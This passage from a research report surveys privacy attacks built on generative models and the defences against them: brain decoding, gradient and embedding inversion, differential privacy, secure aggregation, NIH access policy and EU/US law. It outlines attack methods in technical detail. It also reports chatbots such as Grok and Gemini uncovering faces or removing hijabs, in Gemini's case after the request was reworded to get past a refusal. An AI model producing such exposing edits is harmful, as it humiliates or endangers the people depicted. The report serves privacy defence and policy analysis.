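The researchers then looked for spontaneous inner speech by having two participants count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each count. An ordinary language model might have put the numbers in order by itself, so Kunz and colleagues used one that treated each number independently. The rising pattern must therefore have come from the brain signals.

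Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about something like a favourite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences. They suggest that decoding may work only for thoughts that take a definite verbal form, such as counting or recalling lyrics.

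An implant could still accidentally say aloud what its user meant to keep private, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech also recognised imagined speech at a rate above chance. The researchers tested two safeguards. They trained one decoder to treat imagined speech as silence, which worked on recorded data but still needs a live test. Another system stayed locked until the user imagined a keyword, and in a test with one participant it correctly detected whether the keyword was present 98.75% of the time. Both safeguards limit only the device's output, so they wouldn't stop someone with the raw recordings from running a different decoder on them.

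### Can a person refuse?

Scotti and colleagues, citing the work of Tang's team, note that a person in an MRI scanner can easily disrupt decoding by moving their head slightly or thinking about something unrelated. An unwilling person could also refuse to provide the training scans. Faster software doesn't remove these obstacles. The Princeton system that d'Oleire Uquillas describes in *Reading Minds (Almost)* reconstructs pictures within seconds, but the person still has to lie in a scanner.

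However, resistance may not prevent a false accusation. The diffusion model can still draw a realistic picture from a useless scan, as the experiment with shuffled data showed. An interrogator who scanned an uncooperative suspect might get a clear image of a place the suspect had never seen, with no sign in it that the decoding had failed.

Participants can resist decoding only while someone is recording them. Other researchers can later reanalyse the scans with better decoders. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, StableDiffusionReconstruction scored 82.1% on two-way identification, and Brain-IT now scores 96.4%. The participants in that dataset had agreed to this kind of research, but a patient whose hospital keeps similar recordings may not expect anyone to decode them years later.

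Nobody can yet use these methods to read a passer-by's thoughts. The people most exposed are research volunteers, whose recordings may remain available for years, and people who rely on speech implants, because they can't easily stop their inner speech while the device is recording.

The need for a person's cooperation offers some protection, which would weaken if decoders needed less data from each person. The amount needed for similar picture quality has already fallen from 40 hours to one, and *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) attempts decoding without any training scans from the new person. That person would still have to enter a scanner, so a wearable sensor that worked as well would weaken the protection more. EEG is the obvious candidate, but its signals may contain too little detail. d’Ascoli and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as they used more data, so a company that sold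 EEG headsets to millions of people might be able to decode more accurately than a laboratory can.

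## Which technical defences hold against a strong prior?

The defences that hold best leave an observer nothing of the hidden data to work with. A generative model can only guess at pixels under a solid cover or at an encrypted message without the key, however good the model becomes. Blur and light noise leave some of the original information in place, and better attacks keep recovering more of it. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can gain, but a strict limit usually makes the data or the trained model much less useful.

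| What the defence does | Examples | What a better prior still allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the information | Blur, compression, light noise | Recovery of details that survive faintly | Often small |
| Removes it | Solid masks, deletion | Guesses from whatever remains | Nobody can use the hidden part |
| Replaces it | Synthetic faces, voices or records | Use of anything copied from the original | Realism or accuracy |
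| Limits it mathematically | Differential privacy | A better starting guess | Accuracy |
| Keeps it from the observer | Encryption, secure aggregation | Use of what stays visible, such as totals | Computation and communication |

### Noise on gradients

A blur does the same thing every time, so an attacker can learn to reverse it, as Revelio did. Random noise has no fixed pattern to learn, but diffusion models are trained to remove it, so an attacker can use one to clean up a noisy measurement.

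Using a diffusion model can gain an attacker little when the gradients are noisy. Meng and colleagues added noise to the gradient of a single celebrity photograph and tried to recover the picture with a guided diffusion model. The reconstruction scored 41.1 decibels without noise, then 28.0, 24.1, 15.0 and 9.0 as the noise variance rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 in tenfold steps. At a variance of 0.01, the best earlier attack scored 13.9, which is 1.1 decibels below the diffusion model and equivalent to the diffusion model having a pixel error about 12% smaller. Raising the variance from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the diffusion model's score by about nine decibels.

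Even that gain may be hard to get in practice. The reconstructions improved and then got worse as they began to fit the noise, and the reported scores were taken at their peak. An attacker without the original can't tell when a reconstruction has reached that peak. The diffusion model was also trained on photographs of faces, so it suited the target well.

Noise can make a model much less accurate. In *SVDefense*, Luo, Yau and Song (2025) trained a model to recognise spoken commands across 489 simulated participants. Its accuracy was 78.0% without a defence, 53.5% with Gaussian noise on the gradients and 51.0% with Laplace noise, which produces large values more often. Generating the noise also made training two to three times slower on two kinds of small Nvidia computer, though it made little difference on a Raspberry Pi, where training was already slow.

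More training doesn't necessarily close the gap. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) show that, for a simple bowl-shaped loss and a fixed learning rate, noise can leave the final error above its minimum by up to

η l a² σ² / 2c

Here η is the learning rate, a is the maximum length of a gradient, σ is the noise scale, and l and c describe the shape of the bowl. Doubling the noise scale quadruples this limit. A smaller learning rate lowers the limit but also slows training. Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that training keeps moving in a useful direction.

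### Noise on text embeddings

Attackers have gained much more against noisy embeddings. A common defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in an embedding, which hardly affects searches. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* tests this defence on texts of up to 32 tokens. It scores reconstructions with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share and is 1 for identical texts. Vec2Text reconstructs a text by guessing it, embedding the guess and correcting it. It scored 0.625 on clean embeddings but only 0.192 on noisy ones, even after retraining on noisy data.

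Vec2Text does badly because it compares two noisy embeddings, one of the hidden text and one of its own guess. The difference between them has twice the noise variance of either. As the guess gets closer to the truth, the real difference shrinks and noise makes up most of the measured difference.

The new attack cleans both embeddings before comparing them. Its denoiser learns what embeddings normally look like from noisy examples, so the attacker needs no clean ones. This raised the BLEU score to 0.488, about 154% higher than the retrained Vec2Text's. The score on medical exam questions rose from 0.174 to 0.487. On the longer news articles, it rose only from 0.053 to 0.079, but even clean embeddings gave 0.102.

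The attacker must be able to submit texts to the noisy service, which is realistic for many commercial encoders. They can then estimate the noise level to within about 1% by submitting one text ten times. Doubling the noise to 0.02 gave little extra protection, as an attack trained for the lower level still scored 0.397.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with a different design. The user's device averages the embeddings of every four tokens, adds strong noise and sends the result to a server, whose language model is trained to process such input. The attacker, a fine-tuned GPT-2, tried to reconstruct medical prompts. In one example, it reconstructed a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis as a 28-year-old woman with asthma. Across the test, it recovered about 10% of symptoms, 1% of earlier illnesses and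 fewer than 1% of ages. It identified the patient's sex correctly 59% of the time, little better than chance.

These two results are compatible because the noise levels were very different. If each vector has length 1, as Yoon and colleagues assume in their privacy calculation, their noise is typically about 14 times as long as the vector. The noise that the denoising attack overcame was about 0.28 long.

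With the larger of two language models, strong noise reduced average accuracy on medical and legal questions from 93% to 73%. Accuracy fell only from 95% to 90% on the legal questions, but from 93% to 59% on one set of diagnoses. Averaging 16 tokens instead of four protected the legal prompts better but reduced accuracy on them from 90% to 76%.

Yoon and colleagues also tried an attacker trained on noisy embeddings, so their result doesn't depend entirely on an attacker who ignores the noise. But that attacker used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and had no separate denoising step. The evidence that the defence works comes only from the attacks they tried, because the formal guarantee is too weak to rely on. At the chosen setting, it allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to e¹⁵⁰ for each vector.

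### Removing part of the record

A solid cover removes the pixels beneath it, so a later model has nothing to denoise. A better prior can only improve the guess about what was there. The cover also prevents everyone else from using the hidden part, which matters little for a bystander's face but a great deal for a scan that a doctor needs to plan radiation treatment.

Removing sensitive data doesn't protect it if the same information survives elsewhere. The gap left by a deleted name can reveal the name's width, and neighbouring DNA can reveal a missing variant. Gradients have the same problem. Several defences delete most of a gradient before sending it, but a large model's gradient contains far more numbers than a small picture, so the remaining ones can be enough to reconstruct the picture.

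Luo and colleagues tested four defences that delete part of the gradient or add randomness to the model, and one that scrambles the gradient for the first few rounds of training. They tested each defence against a standard attack, then against a version adapted to that defence. The table shows how well each version of the attack recovered handwritten digits, in decibels. Higher scores mean less privacy.

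| Defence | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PRECODE: adds a random layer to the model | 3.6 | 57.4 |
| CENSOR: scrambles gradients in early rounds | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| DGP: deletes the largest and smallest values | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| Soteria: deletes most of one part of the gradient | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| Prune: deletes the smallest 90% of values | 12.9 | 36.1 |

### Why a test against old attacks proves little

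PRECODE looked like the best of the five defences under the standard attack but was the worst under the adapted one. A hospital that chose its defence using the standard attack scores would have let an attacker reconstruct its images almost perfectly.

An attack can fail because the information is gone or because the attacker has misunderstood how the measurement arose. If the participant has deleted 90% of the values, the standard attack fails because even the true picture's gradient no longer matches. The adapted attack applies the same deletion, T, to its own guesses:

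x̂ = argmin over x of d(T(∇L(x)), T(g))

The attacker can tell which values to delete without a leak, because they arrive as zeros. Once those values are deleted, the true picture matches perfectly and the search can find it. For PRECODE, the attacker searches for the random values along with the picture. For CENSOR, the attacker waits until the scrambling stops. Scrambling throughout training would have reduced accuracy by between 8 and 18 percentage points.

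These changes corrected the forward model and did not require a better generative model. In the tests on federated learning, correcting the forward model also helped attackers more than a new prior did. Hanisch and colleagues proposed testing face anonymisation against an attacker who knows the method, and the same rule applies to gradients.

Luo and colleagues' defence breaks each layer's gradient into patterns and discards the weaker ones, which changes every value instead of deleting a few. It kept accuracy on spoken commands at 79.9% and cut communication by 24% to 49%. They also tested it against an attacker who had learned to reverse it using data like the victim's. That attacker scored 14.3 decibels, compared with 15.6 to 15.9 against noise. This is a fair start, but an independent test would be more convincing, because the developers of a defence have little incentive to find the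 attack that breaks it.

### Synthetic faces, voices and records

Replacing a face or voice keeps a recording more natural than blacking it out or silencing it. No model could recover the original face from a new one that had no connection to it. But to be useful, a replacement usually has to copy something from the original, such as the expression, the direction of gaze or the words spoken. An attacker with a better prior can exploit these copied details, and the stronger attackers in the voice anonymisation contest showed how much they can reveal.

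An organisation can also publish a synthetic dataset in place of its records. In *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that generating synthetic data doesn't guarantee privacy, since a diffusion model may memorise its training examples. The medical models that copied patients' scans did this. A synthetic record protects people only if something limits how much the generator learned about each of them.

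### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy sets such a limit. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the result would have been almost as likely without the person's record. The allowance δ is a tiny number, such as 0.00001. No later processing of the result can weaken the guarantee, so it also covers attacks with generative models that don't exist yet.

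Differential privacy limits how much an attacker can improve on their starting guess, not their final success rate. If an attacker could guess a record with probability κ beforehand, their chance after seeing the result is at most about e^ε · κ + δ. With ε = 1, a starting chance of 1% can rise to 2.7%, and a better prior that starts at 20% can rise to 54%. With ε = 10, which researchers often test, the limit for a starting chance of 1% is practically 100%.

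A large ε guarantees almost no privacy, but the noise may still stop real attacks. Anyone choosing ε needs to know how well the noise works against them.

### Turning privacy noise into a denoising task

Schwethelm and colleagues measured this for pictures. They gave the attacker a very strong position, that of a server operator who can change both the model and the error that training tries to reduce. The operator arranges them so that a participant's gradient is simply a copy of the picture. The participant uses DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training, which shrinks each gradient to a maximum length and then adds Gaussian noise. The operator therefore receives

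y = x/λ + ξ

where x is the picture, λ is how much the method shrank it and ξ is the noise. This is a dim, grainy photograph. The attacker can restore the brightness, find the stage of the diffusion model's denoising process that has the same amount of grain, and let the model continue from there. The same pretrained model works for many noise levels. Two traditional denoising programs, which know nothing about the particular kind of picture, did far worse.

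The researchers attacked 5,000 pictures each from collections of small everyday pictures, celebrity faces and ImageNet photographs. They describe the noise by a signal-to-noise ratio, μ, and a lower μ means more privacy. When μ was well above 20, the reconstructions closely resembled the originals. At around 20, their details began to differ, but the general kind of object, the colours and a person's apparent gender often stayed the same. At 5 and below, the reconstructions were no more like the originals than other pictures from the same collection were. In one example, hair colour stayed the same in repeated attempts down to a μ of 20, and gender down to 5.

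By the standard conversion, a μ of 5 corresponds to an ε of about 33 for a single release, if the maximum gradient length is 1 and δ is 0.00001. The attack had already failed at that setting, even though the formal guarantee is nearly worthless there, since it allows a result to become more than 100 trillion times as likely. An ε of 33 is still not a safe choice, because an operator who receives the same picture with fresh noise in 16 rounds can average the copies, which cuts the noise to a quarter and raises μ from 5 to 20.

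### Priors that match and priors that don't

The attack also depends on the diffusion model's training data. Schwethelm and colleagues used a model trained on one set of small images to reconstruct images from a very similar set, then used an ImageNet model to reconstruct faces and chest X-rays. The less the training images resembled the target, the less noise it took to stop the attack. With little noise, even the mismatched models gave reasonable reconstructions.

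A hospital can't rely on a mismatch, though, because an attacker could train a model on a public X-ray collection like the one used in this test instead of on everyday photographs.

The match between prior and target helps explain why existing mathematical bounds describe this attacker poorly. The practical form of reconstruction robustness assumes that the attacker has 256 images, one of which is the target. Picking out the target gives a perfect copy, so the bound greatly overstates what an attacker without that image can do. A bound by Ziller and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows nothing about images. It treats the noise as error that the attacker can't remove, but the diffusion model easily achieved a lower error than the bound predicted. The predicted error also varies with image size, even when the images are equally hard to reconstruct.

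The pessimistic bound is more realistic if the attacker only wants to identify a picture from a list of candidates. Schwethelm and colleagues compared each reconstruction of a small picture with a list of 256 candidates and chose the most similar one. The success rate came close to the bound, even though the diffusion model had never seen the list. Data owners should therefore take the bound seriously if their records appear on someone else's list of candidates.

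### Using the attack as an audit

Schwethelm and colleagues suggest that data owners run the attack on their own pictures. A manager who can't interpret ε can see whether the restored face is recognisable.

An attacker without the original can produce several versions and look for features that stay the same. The average similarity between five versions was a good estimate of their similarity to the original, because if the model draws correctly from the posterior, the original is statistically just one more draw. The estimate therefore depends on having the right prior, and the researchers tested it with models trained on the same kind of pictures. A model trained only on smiling faces could produce five similar versions of a frowning man that all wrongly show him smiling.

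The audit probably exaggerates the danger in most real systems, because participants can often detect or block an operator who alters the model in this way. The attacker also knows how much noise the participant added and how much the method shrank the picture, but these advantages matter less. Estimating the noise from the picture made the results only slightly worse, and trial and error gives a good value for the shrinking. But a better diffusion model or several rounds of training could reveal more than the audit did, so although the audit can show that a setting is unsafe, a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe.

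### PAC privacy and what lies beyond the prior

Miao and colleagues try to limit reconstruction directly. Suppose a private photograph shows a woman in front of some trees. Anyone can imagine trees, so a reconstruction that contains them reveals little. PAC privacy, the framework they use, counts only what the attacker learns beyond the prior. If κ is the best chance of reconstructing a record from general knowledge and s is the best chance after seeing the release, it requires

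s · ln(s/κ) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − κ)) ≤ β

The left side is zero when the release doesn't help and grows as s rises above κ. If a public model can already draw a celebrity's face, drawing it again doesn't count as a loss. The same would apply to a private person whose photographs were in a public model's training data.

The method starts with a public diffusion model and trains a small add-on on the private pictures. It repeats the training on resampled data to see how much the add-on varies, then adds noise once to the final version. DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, which usually does more damage. Miao and colleagues compared the two by training classifiers on synthetic pictures from each and testing them on real pictures. At privacy budgets they consider equal to an ε of 10, accuracy rose from 37.2% with DP-SGD to 43.1% with the new method on clothing, from 35.5% to 39.6%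 on satellite pictures and from 14.1% to 26.4% on blood cells. Random guessing among the eight types of blood cell would score 12.5%, and even 26.4% is too low to be much use in a clinic.

The comparison also favours the new method, because the budgets are equal only for one starting chance of a successful attack. By the paper's formulas, that chance is 4.7% when ε = 3. At the same ε, an attacker who starts with a 1% chance can reach at most 20% under differential privacy but 72% under the matching PAC limit. Real attacks may fall far below these limits, but some of the new method's extra accuracy comes from a looser guarantee.

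PAC privacy also assumes the attacker knows less. It treats the private records as random draws from a known population, whereas differential privacy holds even if the attacker knows every record but one. The proof for PAC privacy uses the true variation of the add-on, which the program can only estimate.

In a test on celebrity faces, it is hard to tell usefulness from leakage because a closer resemblance is better for someone who wants pictures of herself but worse for someone whose face the dataset was meant to hide. Each add-on learned one person's face from 12 photographs, and Miao and colleagues counted it as a success when the generated face resembled that person. Recognition software gave an average similarity of 0.103 with the new method and 0.002 with DP-SGD at an ε of 10. In Cooper and Farid's tests with the same software, strangers averaged 0.04 and two photographs of one person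 averaged 0.71.

### Encryption and secure aggregation

A generative prior has no data to work from if the attacker never receives any in readable form. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without reading them, and multi-party computation splits a calculation so that no party sees all the inputs. Ren and Zhang say both offer strong protection in theory but require substantial computation and communication. Luo and colleagues consider these requirements prohibitive for small devices. Encryption also leaves some information visible, as the attacks on chatbot traffic showed.

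Secure aggregation is a less demanding compromise, in which the server can recover only the total of the participants' updates. Suppose two hospitals want to add 40 and 60, and share a secret random number, 913. One sends 40 + 913 = 953, and the other sends 60 − 913 = −853. The server adds the messages and gets 100, but can't recover either hospital's value. Real systems mask every number in an update similarly, usually among many participants. The masks cancel out, so in principle the model loses no accuracy.

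The total that secure aggregation reveals still carries information about the pictures that contributed to it, and a prior can help an attacker separate them. As with simple averaging, a larger group hides each participant better. An operator who tampers with the model may also make one participant's data stand out in the total. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues described an attack on federated learning protected by both secure aggregation and differential privacy, and Schwethelm and colleagues built on it.

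Combining noise with a system that shows the server only the participants' total can still reduce the amount of noise needed for privacy. If 100 participants each add enough noise to protect themselves from the server, the total contains 100 times the noise variance that one of them needed. If the server sees only the total, each participant can add a hundredth of the variance they would need alone, and the total is still noisy enough. This works only if most participants add their share and keep it secret from the server's operator, who can subtract any noise that participants reveal.

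## Who controls access to these models and data, and what does the law require?

A reconstruction requires a record, a model and someone willing to run it, and different organisations control each one. Restricting access to the record seems to protect people best, because anyone can already download capable models and nobody can recall them. Chatbot refusals mainly stop casual users from producing false faces. In EU law, whether a record is anonymous depends on how easily its holder could identify the person, so more records can fall under the law as attacks get easier. US health-privacy law lets hospitals de-identify records by removing a list of details, and the list doesn't change when attacks improve.

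### Four safeguards and who could apply them

Amballa and colleagues have a sampler that restores images, music and other data. They call for careful choice of training data, access controls for sensitive uses, tests for misuse, and safeguards designed for each field. They don't say who should apply these measures, so the second column below is an inference.

| Safeguard | Who could apply it | Example |
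|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Whoever trains the model | Leaving patients' scans out of a public model |
| Access controls | Archives, model developers, online services | Reviewing each request for a set of genomes |
| Tests for misuse | Developers or outside testers | Checking whether a chatbot will uncover a hidden face |
| Safeguards for each field | Hospitals, courts, newsrooms, app makers | Cutting the face out of a head scan |

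Researchers who publish a new method have little control over who can access the models and data it is used with. Amballa and colleagues made their code public so that others could reproduce their results. On a checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, they answered "not applicable" to a question about safeguards for models or data with a high risk of misuse. They wrote, "Our work poses no such risks," which seems to conflict with the privacy warning in the same paper. They may have thought the question covered only new models and datasets, since they report releasing neither. But their method works with models that other people have trained, so an attacker wouldn't need one from them.

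The main objection to access controls is that capable models, including Stable Diffusion, StyleGAN and many language models, are already free to download. The model that restored faces despite being trained on bedroom images suggests that an attacker may not even need one trained on similar data. The usual reply is that attackers also need the record, sometimes a specialised model, and an easy tool if they have no technical skill.

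### Restricting the record

The objection is weakest here, because no model can restore a record that the attacker doesn't have. An archive can still decide who gets its scans and genomes, although it's too late to restrict a photograph that is already on the web.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the country's medical research and sets conditions on how researchers share the data. In a draft policy, NIH (2025) proposed controlled access for 11 types of data about people, including genomes, health data, precise locations and images of the face or head. An archive would have to review each request, verify who is asking, meet a security standard and restrict sharing with certain countries. Registering users would not be enough. Institutions could still share data openly if participants had explicitly agreed and the risk was very low, or if federal law or an international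 agreement allowed it.

The draft doesn't require controls on data that researchers shared before the policy takes effect. It covers face recognition templates but doesn't list embeddings of DNA or medical notes. A DNA embedding might count as genomic data, which the draft defines as data "representing the nucleic acid sequences" in a human cell. That reading would make sense because Kreuer and colleagues recovered most short sequences exactly from two models' embeddings.

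NIH also says it may advise against controlling access to some data, such as variant frequencies averaged over many people. Homer's attack is a reason for caution, because it used such averages to detect whether a person was in a study. But the attacker needs that person's DNA first, so the case for sharing averages openly is still reasonable for large studies of ordinary traits.

The public could comment until 18 March 2026, and NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) collects the responses.

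Approved users of NIH's controlled data also sign an agreement not to pass the data on without permission or try to identify participants. This can deter a university researcher who might lose access or funding, but it doesn't stop someone who steals the data. The agreement also depends on enforcement, and the draft cites a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively and comprehensively. The draft gives no figures on how often users break the rules, so it is hard to tell how much the agreements achieve.

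An archive can also remove sensitive parts of a record before sharing it. *Development of a defacing algorithm to protect the privacy* (O'Sullivan‐Steben, Galarneau and Kildea, 2025) describes a method for CT scans used to plan radiation for head and neck cancers. The method cuts away the front of the head from the bottom of the eyes upwards, but keeps any part the treatment targets. It also trims the accompanying treatment files, because software can draw a patient's face from the body outline they contain.

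The test included 70 patients who had each had two scans. Face recognition software matched 97% of the original scans to the same patient's other scan, but only 4% after defacing. The matching threshold was loose and also accepted 11% of pairs of different patients, so a defaced scan was no more likely to match the right patient than a different one.

The test measured this benefit, but it didn't include an attacker who fills in the missing part of the face. The method leaves the mouth and chin in place, and Schwarz and colleagues matched far more defaced scans after filling the gap with an average face. The program also couldn't process 36 of 829 scans automatically because nobody had outlined the eyes. An archive would need to catch those scans before releasing the rest.

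Companies could similarly limit how many stored embeddings one account can download. This might stop vec2vec, which needed tens of thousands of embeddings from an unknown encoder, but it wouldn't stop Vec2Text, which can work on a single embedding if the attacker can query the encoder. These are inferences from what the attacks require, so a company would have to test the limit before relying on it.

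### Restricting the model

A developer can withhold a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and let people use the model only through the developer's servers, or it can give the weights only to approved applicants. Neither approach does much to limit access to general image models, because good ones are already public.

The case is stronger for a model trained on records that outsiders can't get. A hospital's model might leak its patients' data, which an open model can't do if it never trained on that data.

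NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled-access genomic data, and the model's weights, as derivatives of that data. Researchers may train such a model if NIH has approved the use. They may share it only with collaborators who also have approved access. They must delete it when the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project. They may not enter the data into public chatbots.

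The notice dates from March 2025 and was still in force in August 2026. In a request for comments on the same subject, NIH calls the restriction a temporary pause and cites memorisation as one reason for it.

The open-model objection is a weak argument against the rule, but there is little evidence of the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Neither Nemecek and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues extracted a patient's genome from a model. The rule also prevents other hospitals from using or checking a restricted model unless their researchers get approval too. The notice makes no exception for models trained with differential privacy.

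A pause on releasing models seems reasonable while researchers work out how to test for leaks, because nobody can take back weights once they are public. A permanent ban would be too broad, and NIH could instead allow the release of models that pass a strict memorisation test. The test would have to examine more than the model's output, since López Amado and colleagues found that an image model can retain pictures it almost never generates.

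NIH already lets researchers use a reference panel for imputation without receiving a copy. They upload genotypes to a secure server which, according to NIH's draft policy, fills in the missing variants, encrypts the results, deletes the data after seven days and has defences against certain attacks. NIH asks in the draft whether approved researchers should be allowed to run such servers themselves, provided that they protect the panel and that a federal agency funds or operates the server.

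An operator could offer a generative model in the same way. Users might still extract training data with the right prompts, as researchers did with Stable Diffusion, but the operator could limit the number of queries and investigate suspicious ones, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

### Restricting the service

Chatbots make reconstruction available to people who couldn't set up a model themselves. Chatbot operators can refuse requests, but the evidence suggests they do so inconsistently.

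Bellingcat found that Grok produced images for 27 of 31 requests to uncover faces in the Epstein files. After Bellingcat contacted X, Grok ignored 14 of 16 such requests and answered others with completely different images, according to Landymore in *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children's Faces in the Epstein Files*. X never replied to Bellingcat, so the reason for the change is unclear.

This suggests that an operator can block a common kind of request within days. But the samples were small, and Bellingcat could find only public requests and didn't measure whether people switched to another tool. A month earlier, X had restricted Grok's image editing after users created sexualised pictures of real people, but those restrictions evidently didn't apply to requests to uncover a face.

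Other chatbots have similar gaps. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that the *Guardian* asked four chatbots to alter AI-generated portraits. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a dress. Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, but removed it after the testers reworded the request. Claude can't edit images, and replied that it wouldn't remove a hijab even if it could.

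The hair in the edited pictures was invented, as were the faces Grok drew under the black boxes. Publishing such a picture of a real woman could still humiliate or endanger her. The *Guardian* ran its tests after a French member of parliament posted a photograph of a Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It is unclear who edited the picture or with what software.

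The tests used pictures of people who don't exist, but it seems doubtful that chatbots are generally stricter with photographs of real people. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT and Gemini remove masks from photographs of US senators, who are among the easiest people for a company to recognise and protect.

Filters that detect nudity will miss many requests that expose someone in other ways. A broader filter would block some legitimate requests, because restoring a torn family portrait and uncovering a stranger's face can require the same edit. An operator could reasonably allow the first and refuse the second, but it would have to judge the purpose from a short request and a picture.

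Refusals by Grok to uncover faces could prevent a lot of harm even if they stopped no experts. Most of the people making these requests were probably not determined attackers. They typed a sentence on a social network, and the results appeared where millions of people could see them. The availability of open models is a stronger objection to refusals than to other controls, because a determined attacker can use a model with no filter.

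However, they mainly prevent false exposure, because Grok could only invent a face where a solid black box hid the real one. To protect the real face, the US Department of Justice had to cover it properly before releasing the files.

### Publishing attacks

Researchers who find an attack can warn the affected companies before publishing it. This works best when a company can fix the problem for everyone. For example, several chatbot providers changed how they send replies after McDonald and Bar Or warned them.

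Warnings about blur, such as those from Zhai and colleagues, are less useful. A software company can add a warning or offer a solid cover, but it can't fix the blurred photographs people have already published.

Researchers also have to decide whether to release the code for an attack. Releasing it lets others check the result and test defences, but also saves an attacker weeks of work. The NeurIPS checklist that Amballa and colleagues completed encourages authors to share code but doesn't require it. Its suggestions for reducing misuse include controlled release of models and publishing defences along with attacks.

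Withholding code delays misuse less than it used to, because AI systems can now write much of the code from a paper's description. The delay could still be worthwhile when a fix is on the way. But nobody can fix old blurred photographs that are vulnerable to an attack, so a delay only postpones the problem, and the people in them may be better off knowing about it. The case for withholding trained attack models and collections of labelled faces is stronger, since these take more effort to replace.

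### When does EU law treat a record as anonymous?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. A person is identifiable if someone has means that they are "reasonably likely" to use to identify that person. Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous confirmed European court decides* lists the factors as the cost and time required, the technology available and how that technology is developing. Data are anonymous only if the risk of identification is non-existent or insignificant.

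A September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court clarified whose means of identifying people count. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, followed the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). It collected their comments, replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to an outside firm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the people who commented about the transfer.

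Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports the Court's decision that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. The Court also decided that the SRB's duty to inform them depended on its own position when it collected the comments, regardless of whether the outside firm could identify anyone. For the firm, the coded comments might not be personal data. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data* quotes the Court as finding that coded data are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person".

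The same record can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. Suppose a hospital sends embeddings of its medical notes to a company that runs a search database. The embeddings are personal data for the hospital, which has the notes and the patients' names. For the company, that depends on whether it could reasonably turn the embeddings back into text that identifies someone.

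A company that holds text embeddings would find it hard to claim that it can't identify people from them, since Vec2Text recovered most of the full names in short excerpts of hospital notes. The company would have a better argument if it held only embeddings of long passages without names, or if tests showed that strong noise kept even a prepared attacker from recovering the text.

The legal test doesn't set a numerical threshold for an insignificant risk. Jwa and colleagues' highest estimate of the chance of identifying a person from a defaced head scan was under 1%, or nearly 9% if the attacker filled in the missing face. A regulator could reach different conclusions about the same scan depending on how much skill and data it expects an attacker to have.

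Whether a text counts as personal data can also change over time. Publishers could once argue that nobody would spend hours linking an anonymous account to a person, but Lermen and colleagues' AI agent did it for a few dollars. A regulator that considers cost and available technology should now treat more online writing as personal data, but that won't retrieve copies of texts that publishers have already released as anonymous.

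The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. Sweden's regulator had shown similar concern about locally trained models in the hospital pilot.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One would have altered the GDPR's definition of personal data so that data need not count as personal just because they could be used to identify someone. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU regulators objected. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal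 data".

Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, also opposed the change. They agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on coded data and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). It would also allow some use of sensitive data to develop AI systems, with safeguards.

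Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. That could take some time, given the number of proposed amendments. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy. The current definition applies until the institutions agree on a change.

The definition matters for reconstruction because companies hold many records that look anonymous to them but that someone else could restore. A narrower definition could free a company from the GDPR's security rules even though a thief might identify everyone in its database. A broader one, covering any record that anyone could conceivably restore, would put almost all research data under the GDPR. The Court's approach avoids both extremes, but an organisation has to keep up with the latest attacks to know whether the law applies to it.

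### US rules on health records and brain data

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. They can delete 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates, full-face photographs and voice prints, or they can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Once records meet either standard, HIPAA no longer restricts their use.

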